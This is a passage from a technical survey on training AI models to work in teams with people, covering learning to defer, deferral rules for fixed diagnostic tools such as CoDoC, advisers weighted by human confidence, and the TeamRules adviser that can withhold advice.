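The same formula explains the adviser that switched itself off. If a model is calibrated, $q$ equals $p$ and its expected utility on an accepted case is $(2p-1)^2$. This exceeds the person's 0.5 only when $p$ is above about 0.85, but accepting raises the real utility once $p$ passes 0.75. Calibrated answers between those two values therefore lower the measured utility while raising the real one. In the draft, the linear log-loss models were right on 73% of Fico cases and 68% of Recidivism cases, so many of their confident answers probably fell in this range. How training reached the flat region is less clear, because the gradient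 on accepted cases mostly pushes confidence up. The standard penalty on large weights, which pulls confidence down, is one possible cause.

On balance, expected utility rewards overstated confidence, though Bansal and colleagues hold that it favours well-calibrated models. They have a point about mistakes, because a wrong answer that the person accepts scores −0.98 at 99% confidence and −0.52 at 76%, whereas the realised payoff is −1 for both. But the score for a right answer rises with confidence as fast as the score for a wrong one falls, and right answers usually outnumber wrong ones among those the person accepts.

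The draft's logarithm avoids that reward. Where the person accepts, its loss equals log-loss minus a constant, so overstating confidence doesn't improve the expected loss. This may be why realised payoff held up better in the draft, and it would also help to explain why so many of the draft's models hardly changed. A model already calibrated by log-loss has little room to improve on the cases the person accepts, and the loss has no gradient on the others. However, the logarithm favours leaving the work to the person even more, so a calibrated prediction has a lower expected loss than the flat region only when its confidence is above about 0.92.

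Overstated confidence also makes the model less useful to anyone with different payoffs. If a mistake has a payoff of −9 and the person never errs, she should accept an answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the model reports 100% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, she will accept them and average −1, when solving the cases herself would earn 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues give a similar example with bets, in which a forecaster always reports 100% confidence and is right 80% of the time. It beats a constant forecast of 50% on a standard accuracy score, but someone who bets at nine-to-one odds earns 0.3 per round by following it and 0.4 by following the constant forecast. They prove that no one who follows well-calibrated forecasts does much worse than she would with the constant forecast, whatever her payoffs.

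### The person's skill and the cost of mistakes

When Bansal and colleagues made the simulated person right on only 80% of cases, the linear model no longer switched itself off on Fico and Recidivism, and instead improved on the cases she accepts. They suggest that a less accurate person leaves more cases on which the AI can help. The bias in expected utility also shrinks. The person's utility from working alone is now 0.1 per case, so an honest answer has a higher expected utility from a confidence of about 0.66, instead of 0.85. Accepting the answer is actually better from 0.55.

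A model whose answers the person never accepts can be better for the team than one whose advice does harm. In the draft, Bansal and colleagues raised the penalty for a mistake and found that log-loss models could leave the team worse off than the person alone. This happened with the linear model on Fico at a penalty of 7, and with the network on MIMIC at a penalty of 500. A rational person who sees well-calibrated confidence can't do worse on average than she would alone, so the models must have been overconfident on some of the answers she accepted. At a penalty of 7, she accepts answers from about 94% confidence. If those answers are right only 90% of the time, her average utility is 0.2 per case instead of the 0.5 she gets alone. When a log-loss model left the team below the value of the person alone, training with the team loss tended to bring utility back towards that value.

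Each dataset had its largest gain from team training at a different penalty for mistakes, and the gain did not simply grow with the penalty. A developer therefore can't tell from the stakes alone whether team training is worthwhile.

### Training on realised payoff

Realised payoff, the obvious alternative training objective, is even flatter than $\psi$. It changes only when the model's confidence crosses the threshold or its top answer changes, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Decision-focused learning, which trains predictive models on the quality of the resulting decisions, has the same problem. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) describes most work on such problems as trying to get around these zero gradients. Some methods smooth the decision problem so that small changes in a prediction have small effects. Others use a surrogate loss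 that still reflects decision quality.

Smoothing alone may not be enough. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with a one-variable problem, which is to choose a number $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes $yw$, using a prediction of $y$. The best choice is 1 if $y$ is negative and 0 if it is positive, so when the true $y$ is positive, a negative prediction leads to the wrong choice. Smoothing gives the loss a slope for predictions just below zero but leaves it flat for lower ones, which are the furthest from the truth. A suitable surrogate loss slopes towards the right answer at every negative prediction. Like the smoothed loss, the team loss has a slope over only part of its range.

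A surrogate can also mislead, as expected utility seems to have done here, because a low value doesn't always mean good decisions. Gupta and Huang (2024), in *Decision-Focused Learning with Directional Gradients*, offer a family of surrogates that come closer to the true decision loss as the data grow. With enough data, minimising one yields the best decisions that the chosen kind of model can support, even if no model of that kind can represent the truth. Earlier surrogates lacked this guarantee, which applies when the model's capacity is limited and team training is therefore most useful. The choice between Accept and Solve has the form their method requires, since the person picks the option with the best predicted payoff.

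Huang and colleagues avoid designing a surrogate by hand. While the model trains, a second algorithm keeps adjusting the loss function and receives a reward when an adjustment improves the chosen measure on held-out data. The measure needn't be smooth, so it could be realised payoff. They tested the method on image classification and similarity, not on teams.

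## How is a model trained together with the choice of when to ask a person?

Developers can train a system's choice of when to hand a case to a person together with the model's answers. Researchers call this learning to defer. The training data must include a person's answer to each case as well as the correct answer.

### From rejecting to deferring

In rejection learning, an earlier approach, a system can decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time, so it hands off the cases where the model is least sure, no matter who receives them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own answer. They prove that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case. Otherwise, it can be better for the model to answer a case it is unsure about. In their example, a model is bad at detecting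 melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should answer.

The tests used records of criminal defendants and hospital patients, with simulated decision-makers who had one piece of information that the model lacked. In one test, 30% of the decision-maker's answers about younger defendants or male patients were flipped, which made the decision-maker less accurate overall than the model. Compared with rejection learning, the deferring system handed over fewer cases from the group with flipped answers and more from the other group. It was also more accurate than rejection learning at every rate of deferral, and its best versions were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone.

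### The ideal rule and a loss that leads to it

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the objective in its standard form. Let $m(x)$ be the model's answer, $h$ the person's, and $d(x)$ the choice to defer, which is 1 if the system asks the person and 0 if it doesn't. The system loss is the share of cases that end in a mistake:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-d(x))\cdot \mathbf{1}[m(x)\neq y] \;+\; d(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[h\neq y]\big]$$

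The ideal rule follows case by case. If $p_y(x)$ is the true probability of class $y$, $a(x)$ the probability that the person is right, and $c$ the cost of asking, measured in mistakes, the system should

$$\text{defer when}\quad a(x)-c \;\ge\; \max_y\, p_y(x)$$

For the earlier image, the tool's answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the radiologist is right 85% of the time. The tool should therefore ask her unless taking up her time is considered worse than 0.15 of a mistake.

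When the system answers a case itself, the ideal answer is the most probable class, as in ordinary training. Only the choice to defer depends on the person. With unlimited model capacity and data, developers could therefore train the classifier alone, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and compare that estimate with the classifier's confidence. Mozannar and Sontag call this the confidence method and show how it fails when the model's capacity is limited. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. A line fitted to both groups together separates the classes in neither. The best system fits its line to the smaller group and sends the larger group to the expert.

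Like accuracy, the system loss needs a surrogate for training. Mozannar and Sontag's treats "ask the person" as one more class. The network gives every class and the asking option a share, $s$, and the shares add up to 1. The loss on a case is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[h=y]\,\log s_{\text{ask}}$$

If the person was wrong, this is ordinary log-loss. If she was right, the loss also rewards a large share for asking. On average, the shares that minimise it are

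$$s_y=\frac{p_y}{1+a}\qquad\qquad s_{\text{ask}}=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

For the image above, "cancer" gets 0.38, "no cancer" 0.16 and "ask" 0.46, so the system asks a person. Choosing the option with the largest share always matches the ideal rule.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) defines a surrogate loss as consistent if models that approach its lowest possible value also approach the best possible decisions. Madras and colleagues' loss is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag trained their own version of it on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the system learned never to defer. The model's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training favoured the model's answers over the expert's.

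Consistency is a limited guarantee because it assumes a model that can represent anything, and with such a model separate training would also work. In 200 trials on artificial data with two groups and linear models, Mozannar and Sontag's consistent loss only matched the confidence method, while a variant that skips the first term whenever the expert is right beat it by 6.4 percentage points on average. The variant isn't consistent, since it would hand over a case that the expert gets right 60% of the time even if the model could always get that case right. But it stops a weak model from using its capacity on cases the expert can handle.

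A different guarantee, realizable consistency, covers limited models, but only if some available combination of classifier and deferral rule makes no mistakes, which is rarely true in real tasks. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends this guarantee to systems with several experts.

The gains on photographs were smaller. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, the consistent loss beat the confidence method by about one point on average, although with only 2,000 training images it reached 70.1% against 62.3%. Another test simulated a typical human annotator, who was right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% and the confidence method 95.1%, but the joint system asked the person about 48% of the images and the confidence method only 21%. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, the confidence method has the higher team utility once the penalty for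 each question exceeds about 0.09. Mozannar and Sontag trained their system without such a penalty, so training did not discourage it from asking.

### Underfitting and poor calibration

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that adding a fixed cost of this kind to the surrogate makes the loss reward wrong classes too. In a task with 100 classes and a cost of 0.1, if the right class is certain and the person is sure to get the case wrong, the ideal share is 0.10 for the right class and 0.009 for each wrong class. The right class still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent, but a model trained on limited data can easily fail to learn such a small gap. In their test on photographs in 100 classes, the classifier's accuracy fell even on its training images as the cost rose. They propose training with no cost and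 adding it afterwards, either by shifting the threshold for deferral or by retraining only the part that decides when to defer.

The shares can also give impossible estimates of the person's accuracy. By the formula above, $a = s_{\text{ask}}/(1-s_{\text{ask}})$, so a share of 0.6 implies she is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class and another for whether the person will be right. Every estimate then stays between 0 and 1, but the class probabilities no longer add to 1.

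Recent work deals mostly with systems that can choose among several experts, where the denominator $1+a$ becomes 1 plus the sum of all the experts' accuracies. With eight experts who are each right 80% of the time, even a class that is certain to be right gets a share of only 0.14. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that adding useful experts could therefore lower the accuracy of the whole system. Their loss rewards only one expert per case, the one with the highest score among those who were right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that this pushes down the scores of the other experts who were right, so an expert who scores slightly higher early in training can stay ahead permanently, and the system can stop choosing rare specialists. Their method uses one set of outputs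 for the classes and estimates each expert's accuracy independently. In their comparison, it was the only method that improved on a standalone classifier on all three real datasets.

The drawback of separating the tasks is that the class outputs are again trained on every case, as in ordinary training, and the experts' strengths can affect them only through layers that both parts of the network share. Training no longer directly pushes the classifier to concentrate on cases that people find hard, though that was the original argument for training the two together.

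### Fixed and joint training compared

Wilder and colleagues measured how much that pressure helps by comparing two methods. In the fixed method, they trained the model for standalone accuracy, froze it, and then trained the choice of when to ask. In the joint method, they trained both at once.

The simpler of their two designs has one network for the answers and one for a number $q(x)$ between 0 and 1, which says how strongly the system leans towards asking. The joint loss is

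$$\ell\big(y,\; q(x)\,h+(1-q(x))\,m(x)\big)+c\,q(x)$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's probability for each class, and $h$ assigns a probability of 1 to the person's answer. The loss is therefore computed on a blend of the two. Averaging separate losses for the person and the model often made training unstable, though it is the more obvious approach.

Training on the blend pushes the model to improve mainly on the cases it will answer itself. Suppose the person is right and the model gives the right class a probability of only 0.1. If $q$ is 0.9, raising that probability by 0.01 lowers log-loss by about 0.001. If $q$ is 0.1, the same improvement lowers it by about 0.05, over 40 times as much. In use, the system must either ask or not, so it asks when $q$ is greater than $(1-q)$ times the model's confidence. At a $q$ of 0.4, it asks whenever the model is less than 67% confident.

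The other design calculates what the person's answer would be worth, known as its value of information. It uses three networks: one predicts the truth from the case, another predicts what the person will answer, and the last predicts the truth once that answer is known. Suppose the chance of cancer on an image is 30%. Without asking, the system would answer "no cancer" and be right 70% of the time. It predicts a 25% chance that the pathologist will answer "cancer". If she does, the chance of cancer rises to 90%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 10%. Either way, the system would then be right 90% of the time. Her answer would raise its accuracy by 0.2, so it should ask if the penalty for asking is less than that.

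The fixed version trains each network separately and then calibrates it. The joint version repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the value of asking and of not asking, but replace the best answer in each calculation with an average that gives better answers more weight. This removes sudden jumps.
2. Turn the difference between the two values into a soft decision $q$. In the example it is 0.53.
3. Use $q$ to blend the prediction that includes the person's recorded answer with the one that doesn't. Score the blend and add the cost of asking, as in the simpler design.
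4. Adjust all three networks to lower this loss.
5. Every few rounds, recalibrate the networks' probabilities, because the calculation in step 1 depends on them.

Wilder and colleagues tested both designs on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The person's answer was one volunteer's label, and the truth was the consensus of more than 30. CAMELYON16 has 127 images of lymph node tissue that pathologists checked for breast cancer under time pressure. The total loss was the error rate plus the cost of asking. The table shows how far joint training reduced it for the value-of-information models, over costs from 0 to 0.2 per question:

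| Task | Layers | Hidden units | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | – | 38.9% | 21.8 to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 9.0% | 2.1 to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | 8.9% | −1.1 to 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | – | 4.5% | −3.1 to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 1.8% | 0.3 to 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.03% | 0 to 2.3% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 1 | – | 5.1% | −1.3 to 15.2% |
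| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 2 | 20 | 1.9% | −0.8 to 4.9% |
| CAMELYON16, missed cancers count double | 2 | 50 | 1.7% | −0.7 to 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training helps most when the model has little capacity. The table supports this, as do the results for simpler models on CAMELYON16, where joint training cut the loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units but made no difference with 50. The simpler models on Galaxy Zoo are an exception, and Wilder and colleagues don't explain why. Joint training cut the loss there by 10–15% with one layer but by 29% with two.

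They also conclude that joint training helps more when some errors are more serious than others. Doubling the penalty for a missed cancer raised the average gain in all three comparisons in the table, but two of the increases were tiny. With the simpler design, joint training went from a tie to a gain of up to 10%. Many of the differences between the value-of-information models on CAMELYON16 could be due to chance, because there were only 127 images. The Galaxy Zoo differences were all statistically significant.

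The clearest example of a model adapting to people comes from CAMELYON16. Wilder and colleagues used two features to identify a region that contained just 10% of the images but over 68% of the pathologists' errors. In that region, the fixed model had an error rate of 0.29 and the joint model made no errors. In exchange, the joint model made more errors in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The total loss fell by only 2%, and the drop from 0.29 to zero amounts to roughly four images, since the region contained about 13 of the 127. A similar case appears in Galaxy Zoo, which has more data. On one of the five classes, the joint model made more errors than the fixed model when it worked alone, but fewer when it could ask a volunteer.

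### A deferral rule for a model that can't change

Hospitals often can't retrain their diagnostic tools, because regulators have approved a particular version or the manufacturer keeps the model private. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, which leaves the tool unchanged and learns only when to defer to a person. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

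CoDoC's only information about an image is the tool's confidence score. To train it, developers need past cases with the tool's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC estimates how well the clinicians and the tool do at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. Developers choose how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. Because cancers are rare, few past cases have any particular score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results on new cases when data were scarce, and one dataset had only 26 cancers to learn from.

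The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers normally examine each image and may call on a third opinion:

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and the readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the percentages in the table work out to about 20%. These results come from simulations based on past readings, so they assume that radiologists would read a deferred image as they did before.

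On chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tools. With those three, the system correctly cleared 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without the disease, at a similar detection rate. The other two tools were the strongest of the five and much better than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether a better rule could improve on these two by letting CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and training it on the test cases themselves. It still hardly improved on them, so no rule based on their confidence scores alone would have helped much.

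A rule that uses the case as well as the model's output can sometimes do more than one that uses the output alone. Madras and colleagues point out that thresholds on the output can't adjust to a person who is unreliable for one group of cases, unless the output happens to reveal the group. In the UK data, the output partly revealed the women's age group. CoDoC deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the tool was worse than the readers, although it wasn't given their ages.

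### How much of the gain needs retraining?

Dvijotham and colleagues suggest that training the tool and the deferral rule together might add more, but they did not test it. Wilder and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much it adds on Galaxy Zoo. Always asking a volunteer gave more than twice the loss of any other method they plotted, including those with a fixed model, so a well-chosen deferral rule on an unchanged model removed over half of that loss. For two-layer value-of-information models, joint training then removed about 9% of the remaining loss. Most of the improvement over the volunteers therefore needed no retraining. Some of it comes simply from having a good model, but Wilder and colleagues don't report how the model would do if it never asked.

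The one-layer models gained far more from joint training, and theory agrees that capacity matters. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a type of model can split into two classes in every possible way. If $d_m$ is the dimension of the classifier and $d_r$ that of the deferral rule, the largest possible gap in error rate between separate and joint training satisfies

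$$\frac{1}{d_m+1}\;\le\;\text{largest gap}\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_m}$$

The upper limit holds for the best choice of model types with those dimensions. A linear classifier with three inputs has a dimension of 4, so on some task it loses at least 20 points of accuracy when trained separately. If the classifier's dimension is 1,000 and the rule's is 4, the worst gap can be as small as 0.4 points. These figures are worst cases over all possible tasks and people, and they assume both methods find their best solution with unlimited data.

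Separate training can outperform joint training when data is limited. Joint training needs a person's answer on every case it uses, while separate training can fit the classifier to all the cases with a known truth and use the human answers only for the deferral rule. Charusaie and colleagues prove a better error guarantee for separate training when human answers are scarce and the model can represent the best possible classifier. Mozannar and Sontag still trained jointly in their test with the simulated annotator, although they had the annotator's answers for only about 5,000 images. They trained a second model to predict where the annotator would be wrong on another 50,000 and used its predictions in the joint loss.

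Very large models may be too expensive to retrain along with the choice of when to ask a person. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed for this reason and train a separate score that compares how well the model and the expert are likely to do on each case. Developers can then change how often the system defers to the expert by moving a threshold on that score, without any retraining.

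## How is an adviser trained on a model of when people accept its advice?

When a model only advises, developers can't control when the person uses its answer. They use an acceptance model, either a formula or a fitted model, to predict when she will take the advice, and then train the adviser to improve the team's predicted results. In Bansal and colleagues' acceptance model, she takes any answer for which the AI's confidence is high enough. Later methods also account for how sure she is of her own answer or how she has responded to advice before.

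### Weighting cases by the person's confidence

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes that people take advice when they are unsure of their own judgement, a pattern that several earlier experiments found. A person keeps her own answer if her confidence in it, $C$, is above her threshold, $\tau$. Otherwise she adopts the model's answer.

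If developers knew the threshold, they could train the model only on the cases where she takes advice and ignore the rest. They rarely know it, and it differs between people and from one moment to the next. Mahmood and colleagues therefore treat it as random. Let $F(C)$ be the probability that the threshold is below $C$. On a case where her confidence is $C$, she keeps her own answer with probability $F(C)$ and adopts the model's with probability $1-F(C)$. The expected team loss over the training cases is then

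$$\sum_i F(C_i)\,\ell(h_i,y_i)\;+\;\sum_i \big(1-F(C_i)\big)\,\ell(m(x_i),y_i)$$

The first sum contains only her own mistakes, which the model can't change. Training therefore has to minimise only the second sum, which is the ordinary loss with each case weighted by $1-F(C)$. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, $F(C)=C$ and the weight is $1-C$.

In the earlier example with 100 cases, the person is right on 90% of 60 cases and on half of the other 40. Suppose her confidence matches these rates, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.5.

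| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 60 confident cases | 6 | 24 |
| Errors on the 40 unsure cases | 16 | 8 |
| Total errors | 22 | 32 |
| Weighted errors | 8.6 | 6.4 |

Ordinary training would select A, but weighted training selects B. Her own expected errors add 15.4 in either case, so the team's expected total is 24.0 errors with A and 21.8 with B. B's advantage is smaller than in the original example because she now takes advice on only half of the unsure cases and on a tenth of the confident ones.

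The weights depend on the person, not on the adviser, so developers can set them once and then train as usual, which avoids the oscillation that Bansal and colleagues ran into. But in this acceptance model, a person who feels unsure accepts an answer with 51% confidence as readily as one with 99%, so training doesn't reward the adviser for showing her which of its answers to trust.

Weighting affects the result only when the model's capacity is limited, because a model that can learn the true probabilities gives the same answers under any positive weights. If a person is equally likely to accept advice on every case, all the weights are equal and the method is the same as ordinary training.

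### How the weights did in simulations

Mahmood and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with school grades and a test score. Test scores predict admission better than grades for the three quarters of applicants in a privileged group, while grades are the better predictor for the rest. The simulated person judges 90% of the privileged applicants and 60% of the others correctly, and her confidence roughly matches her accuracy. The model is a set of small decision trees that vote, and it has too little capacity to predict admission perfectly for both groups.

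They drew her threshold from five distributions: evenly spread, mostly low, clustered in the middle, clustered at both extremes (U-shaped), and fixed at 0.75. For each distribution, the model with the matching weights improved the team's accuracy the most. Weights for the wrong distribution usually also gave a notable gain, except when the true distribution was U-shaped.

Mahmood and colleagues don't explain this exception, but it may come from the weights. If thresholds are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1, a privileged applicant gets a weight of about 0.2 and any other applicant 0.8. Per 100 applicants, the total weight is 15 for the privileged group and 20 for the smaller one, so the model should concentrate on the smaller group. With U-shaped thresholds, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.7 and the totals are 22 and 18, so the privileged group still matters more. All the other distributions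 favour the smaller group at least as strongly as the even spread does, so each of them pushes the model too far toward that group for a person with U-shaped thresholds.

The gain was also larger when the person was good at judging the privileged majority, the applicants an ordinary model judges best. When she was good at judging other applicants instead, the ordinary model already complemented her, and weighting produced a similar model.

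In another test, the simulated person could be underconfident about applicants she judged well and overconfident about those she judged badly. The confidence-weighted model beat the ordinary one however poor her calibration was. It also beat a model weighted by her actual error rate, especially when her confidence was far off. Weighting by error rate emphasizes the cases where she needs help, including those where she is too confident to accept it. Neither set of weights can do much about mistakes she feels sure of.

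Developers have to estimate real people's confidence. Mahmood and colleagues had about nine people classify each of 500 images, used the share who agreed with the majority as a stand-in for confidence, and trained a network to predict that share for the other training images. In their experiment, the weighted model again made the better teammate. The weights fit an average person, however, and may fit an individual poorly. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of confidence, because people can disagree about an image while each feels certain.

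### When advice has a cost

The weighted model advises on every case, even though an expert it contradicts has to spend time working out which answer is right. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang introduced TeamRules, an adviser that can withhold its advice, in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) and developed it further in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024, revised October 2025).

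In the later version, an expert first answers a yes-or-no question herself. TeamRules then either recommends an answer, with a stated confidence, or withholds advice. The loss on a case is

$$p\cdot V(\hat y)\;+\;(1-p)\cdot V(h)\;+\;\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1}[\hat y\neq h]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the advice, $h$ is the expert's own answer, $V$ is the loss if a given answer becomes final, and $p$ is the probability that she accepts advice that contradicts her. Each contradiction adds $\alpha$ to the loss. If a wrong decision adds 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, ten contradictions add as much as one wrong decision. Withholding advice counts as repeating her own answer, so the loss is $V(h)$.

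TeamRules gives advice only if its expected loss is lower than that of withholding. Suppose all mistakes cost 1 and the contradicting advice is right with probability $r$. There are only two possible answers, so the expert is wrong whenever the advice is right. Advice then lowers her chance of a mistake by $p(2r-1)$, and it is worth giving when

$$p\,(2r-1) > \alpha$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1 and an expert who accepts half of such advice, the advice must be right more than 60% of the time. If she accepts a fifth of it, it must be right more than 75% of the time. If she accepts a tenth or less, no advice is accurate enough. The 2022 version used a cruder rule and gave advice only when $p$ was at least 0.5. That rule would withhold an answer that is certainly right from an expert with a 40% chance of accepting it, even though giving the answer would prevent 0.4 mistakes on average, more than the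 0.1 penalty for advising.

The later rule's weak point is its estimate of $r$, which comes from a separate model that sees the features of the case but not the expert's answer. Suppose the features put the chance of heart disease at 70%, and a cardiologist who is right about 95% of such patients, whether sick or healthy, answers "no disease". If her errors are unrelated to those features, the chance of disease falls to 11%, but the rule still treats advice of "disease" as 70% likely to be right. Training partly makes up for this because it uses her recorded answers, so a rule that often overrules her wrongly has a higher loss.

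In the 2022 version, $p$ depended only on the expert and the case. Wolczynski and colleagues proved that in this case the best adviser minimises its errors weighted by $p$, using the same argument that gives Mahmood and colleagues' weights. In the later version, $p$ also depends on the adviser's stated confidence, so changing the adviser changes the weights. Training then favours answers that are convincing as well as right. A later section discusses the questions this raises about influence.

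### Searching for a set of rules

TeamRules gives its advice through if-then rules, which experts can read and check. An invented example is "if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain during exercise, then heart disease". The stated confidence is the share of training cases covered by the rule on which it is right. Adding or removing a rule changes the loss in jumps, so Wolczynski and colleagues don't train with gradients. They use simulated annealing, a form of guided trial and error:

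1. Generate candidate rules with at most four conditions, each covering at least 5% of the training cases.
2. Start with no rules at all, so the expert decides everything.
3. Pick a training case at random, favouring those that add most to the loss.
4. Add, remove or replace a rule to correct that case, and recalculate the total loss.
5. Keep the change if the loss falls. Sometimes keep a change that raises it, more often early in the search than late, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

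The later version repeats this for 2,000 rounds. The search can cross flat regions like the one that stopped Bansal and colleagues' training, but it works better for a small set of rules than for a large network.

The method needs a lot of data about each expert. The expert has to answer the training cases herself and report her confidence in each answer. She also has to respond to advice from a general-purpose model, on cases where nothing is at stake, so that developers can fit $p$ to her behaviour. The organisation has to supply $\alpha$.

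### Results with simulated experts

Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules only on simulated experts. In the later version, these experts accept advice according to a formula that earlier researchers fitted to people's behaviour. The formula combines the expert's confidence with the AI's, distorts the result in the way people tend to misjudge probabilities, and adds randomness.

TeamRules was compared with an ordinary adviser, a set of rules trained for standalone accuracy that advises on every case. On data about heart disease, credit and staff turnover, the ordinary adviser often left the team worse off than the expert alone, even in settings where it was more accurate than the expert. One simulated cardiologist was right 83% of the time, and the ordinary adviser 78%. The ordinary adviser lowered the cardiologist's results even when there was no penalty for contradictions, while TeamRules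 either improved them or did no harm. When the penalty for a contradiction was more than half the penalty for a mistake, TeamRules mostly withheld its advice.

Another simulated cardiologist diagnosed 90% of men but only 60% of women correctly, and was 97.5% confident in every diagnosis. When TeamRules contradicted this cardiologist, the patient was a woman 65% of the time, although most of the patients were men. The cardiologist was nearly twice as likely to accept advice about women from TeamRules as from the ordinary adviser.

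In a further test, a missed disease carried three times the penalty of a false alarm, and $\alpha$ was zero. The simulated expert missed the disease in 40% of the younger patients who had it and correctly diagnosed 95% of all other patients. Both advisers were trained with these unequal penalties.

| | TeamRules | Ordinary adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in average loss per patient | 0.122 | 0.002 |
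| Part from patients with the disease | 0.218 | 0.081 |
| Part from patients without it | −0.094 | −0.079 |
| Missed diseases corrected, younger patients | 71% | 49% |
| Contradicting advice that was right | 35% | 34% |
| Change in the expert's number of mistakes | +18% | +41% |

This expert gave fewer right answers with TeamRules. The expert missed fewer diseases but raised an even larger number of extra false alarms, which is an improvement only if the 3-to-1 ratio is right.

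The 2022 tests show when selective advice isn't worth having. Wolczynski and colleagues simulated people who were perfect on some cases and right half the time on others, and gave TeamRules full knowledge of when they would accept advice. On the Fico credit data, with no cost for contradictions, the teams' error rates were:

| The person accepts advice | Person alone | TeamRules | Ordinary adviser |
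|---|---|---|---|
| Only where she is weak | 22.9% | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Mostly where she is weak | 22.9% | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Only where she is perfect | 22.0% | 22.0% | 41.2% |

If a person already takes advice only where she needs it, the ordinary adviser can safely advise on every case, and it had the lowest error rate on three of the five datasets. TeamRules has to learn from limited data when to advise, and can get this wrong. Its advantage is largest when people accept advice in the wrong cases, and it protects them mainly by withholding advice. A version of TeamRules that had to advise on every case never did better than the selective version and couldn't adapt as the penalty for contradictions increased.

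### When the acceptance model is wrong

In the 2022 tests, Wolczynski and colleagues also fitted the acceptance model to fewer and fewer of the simulated person's responses, counting each contradiction as 0.3 of a mistake. Even when its acceptance model was only 60–85% accurate, depending on the simulated person, TeamRules generally beat a similar adviser that ignored acceptance and the penalty for contradictions.

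For the later version, the researchers trained TeamRules for one simulated cardiologist and then paired it with others whose responses were increasingly random. The benefit shrank, and in some cases where contradicting the expert was heavily penalized, the team did worse than the expert alone. As a safeguard, the researchers first tried the adviser on separate test cases and withdrew it if it lowered the expert's results. This prevented the losses, but in most cases it made no difference because the adviser wasn't doing harm.

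The withholding rule helps to explain why these errors do limited damage. If the advice really is more likely to be right than wrong, giving it adds at most $\alpha$ to the team's average loss, even if the expert always rejects it. If developers underestimate how often she accepts, TeamRules withholds useful advice and she decides as she would have alone. Errors about who is right do more damage. In the example of the cardiologist who answers "no disease", if she accepted advice with an 11% chance of being right half the time, giving it would add about 0.39 mistakes on average, plus the penalty $\alpha$ for contradicting her.

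Real experts may also be harder to predict than simulated ones. The acceptance model in the later tests ranked accepted advice above rejected advice more than 90% of the time, but the simulated experts' responses depended mainly on two numbers, both available to the model. A real cardiologist might also reject advice because she is tired or the last suggestion was wrong.

### Advice on a sequence of decisions

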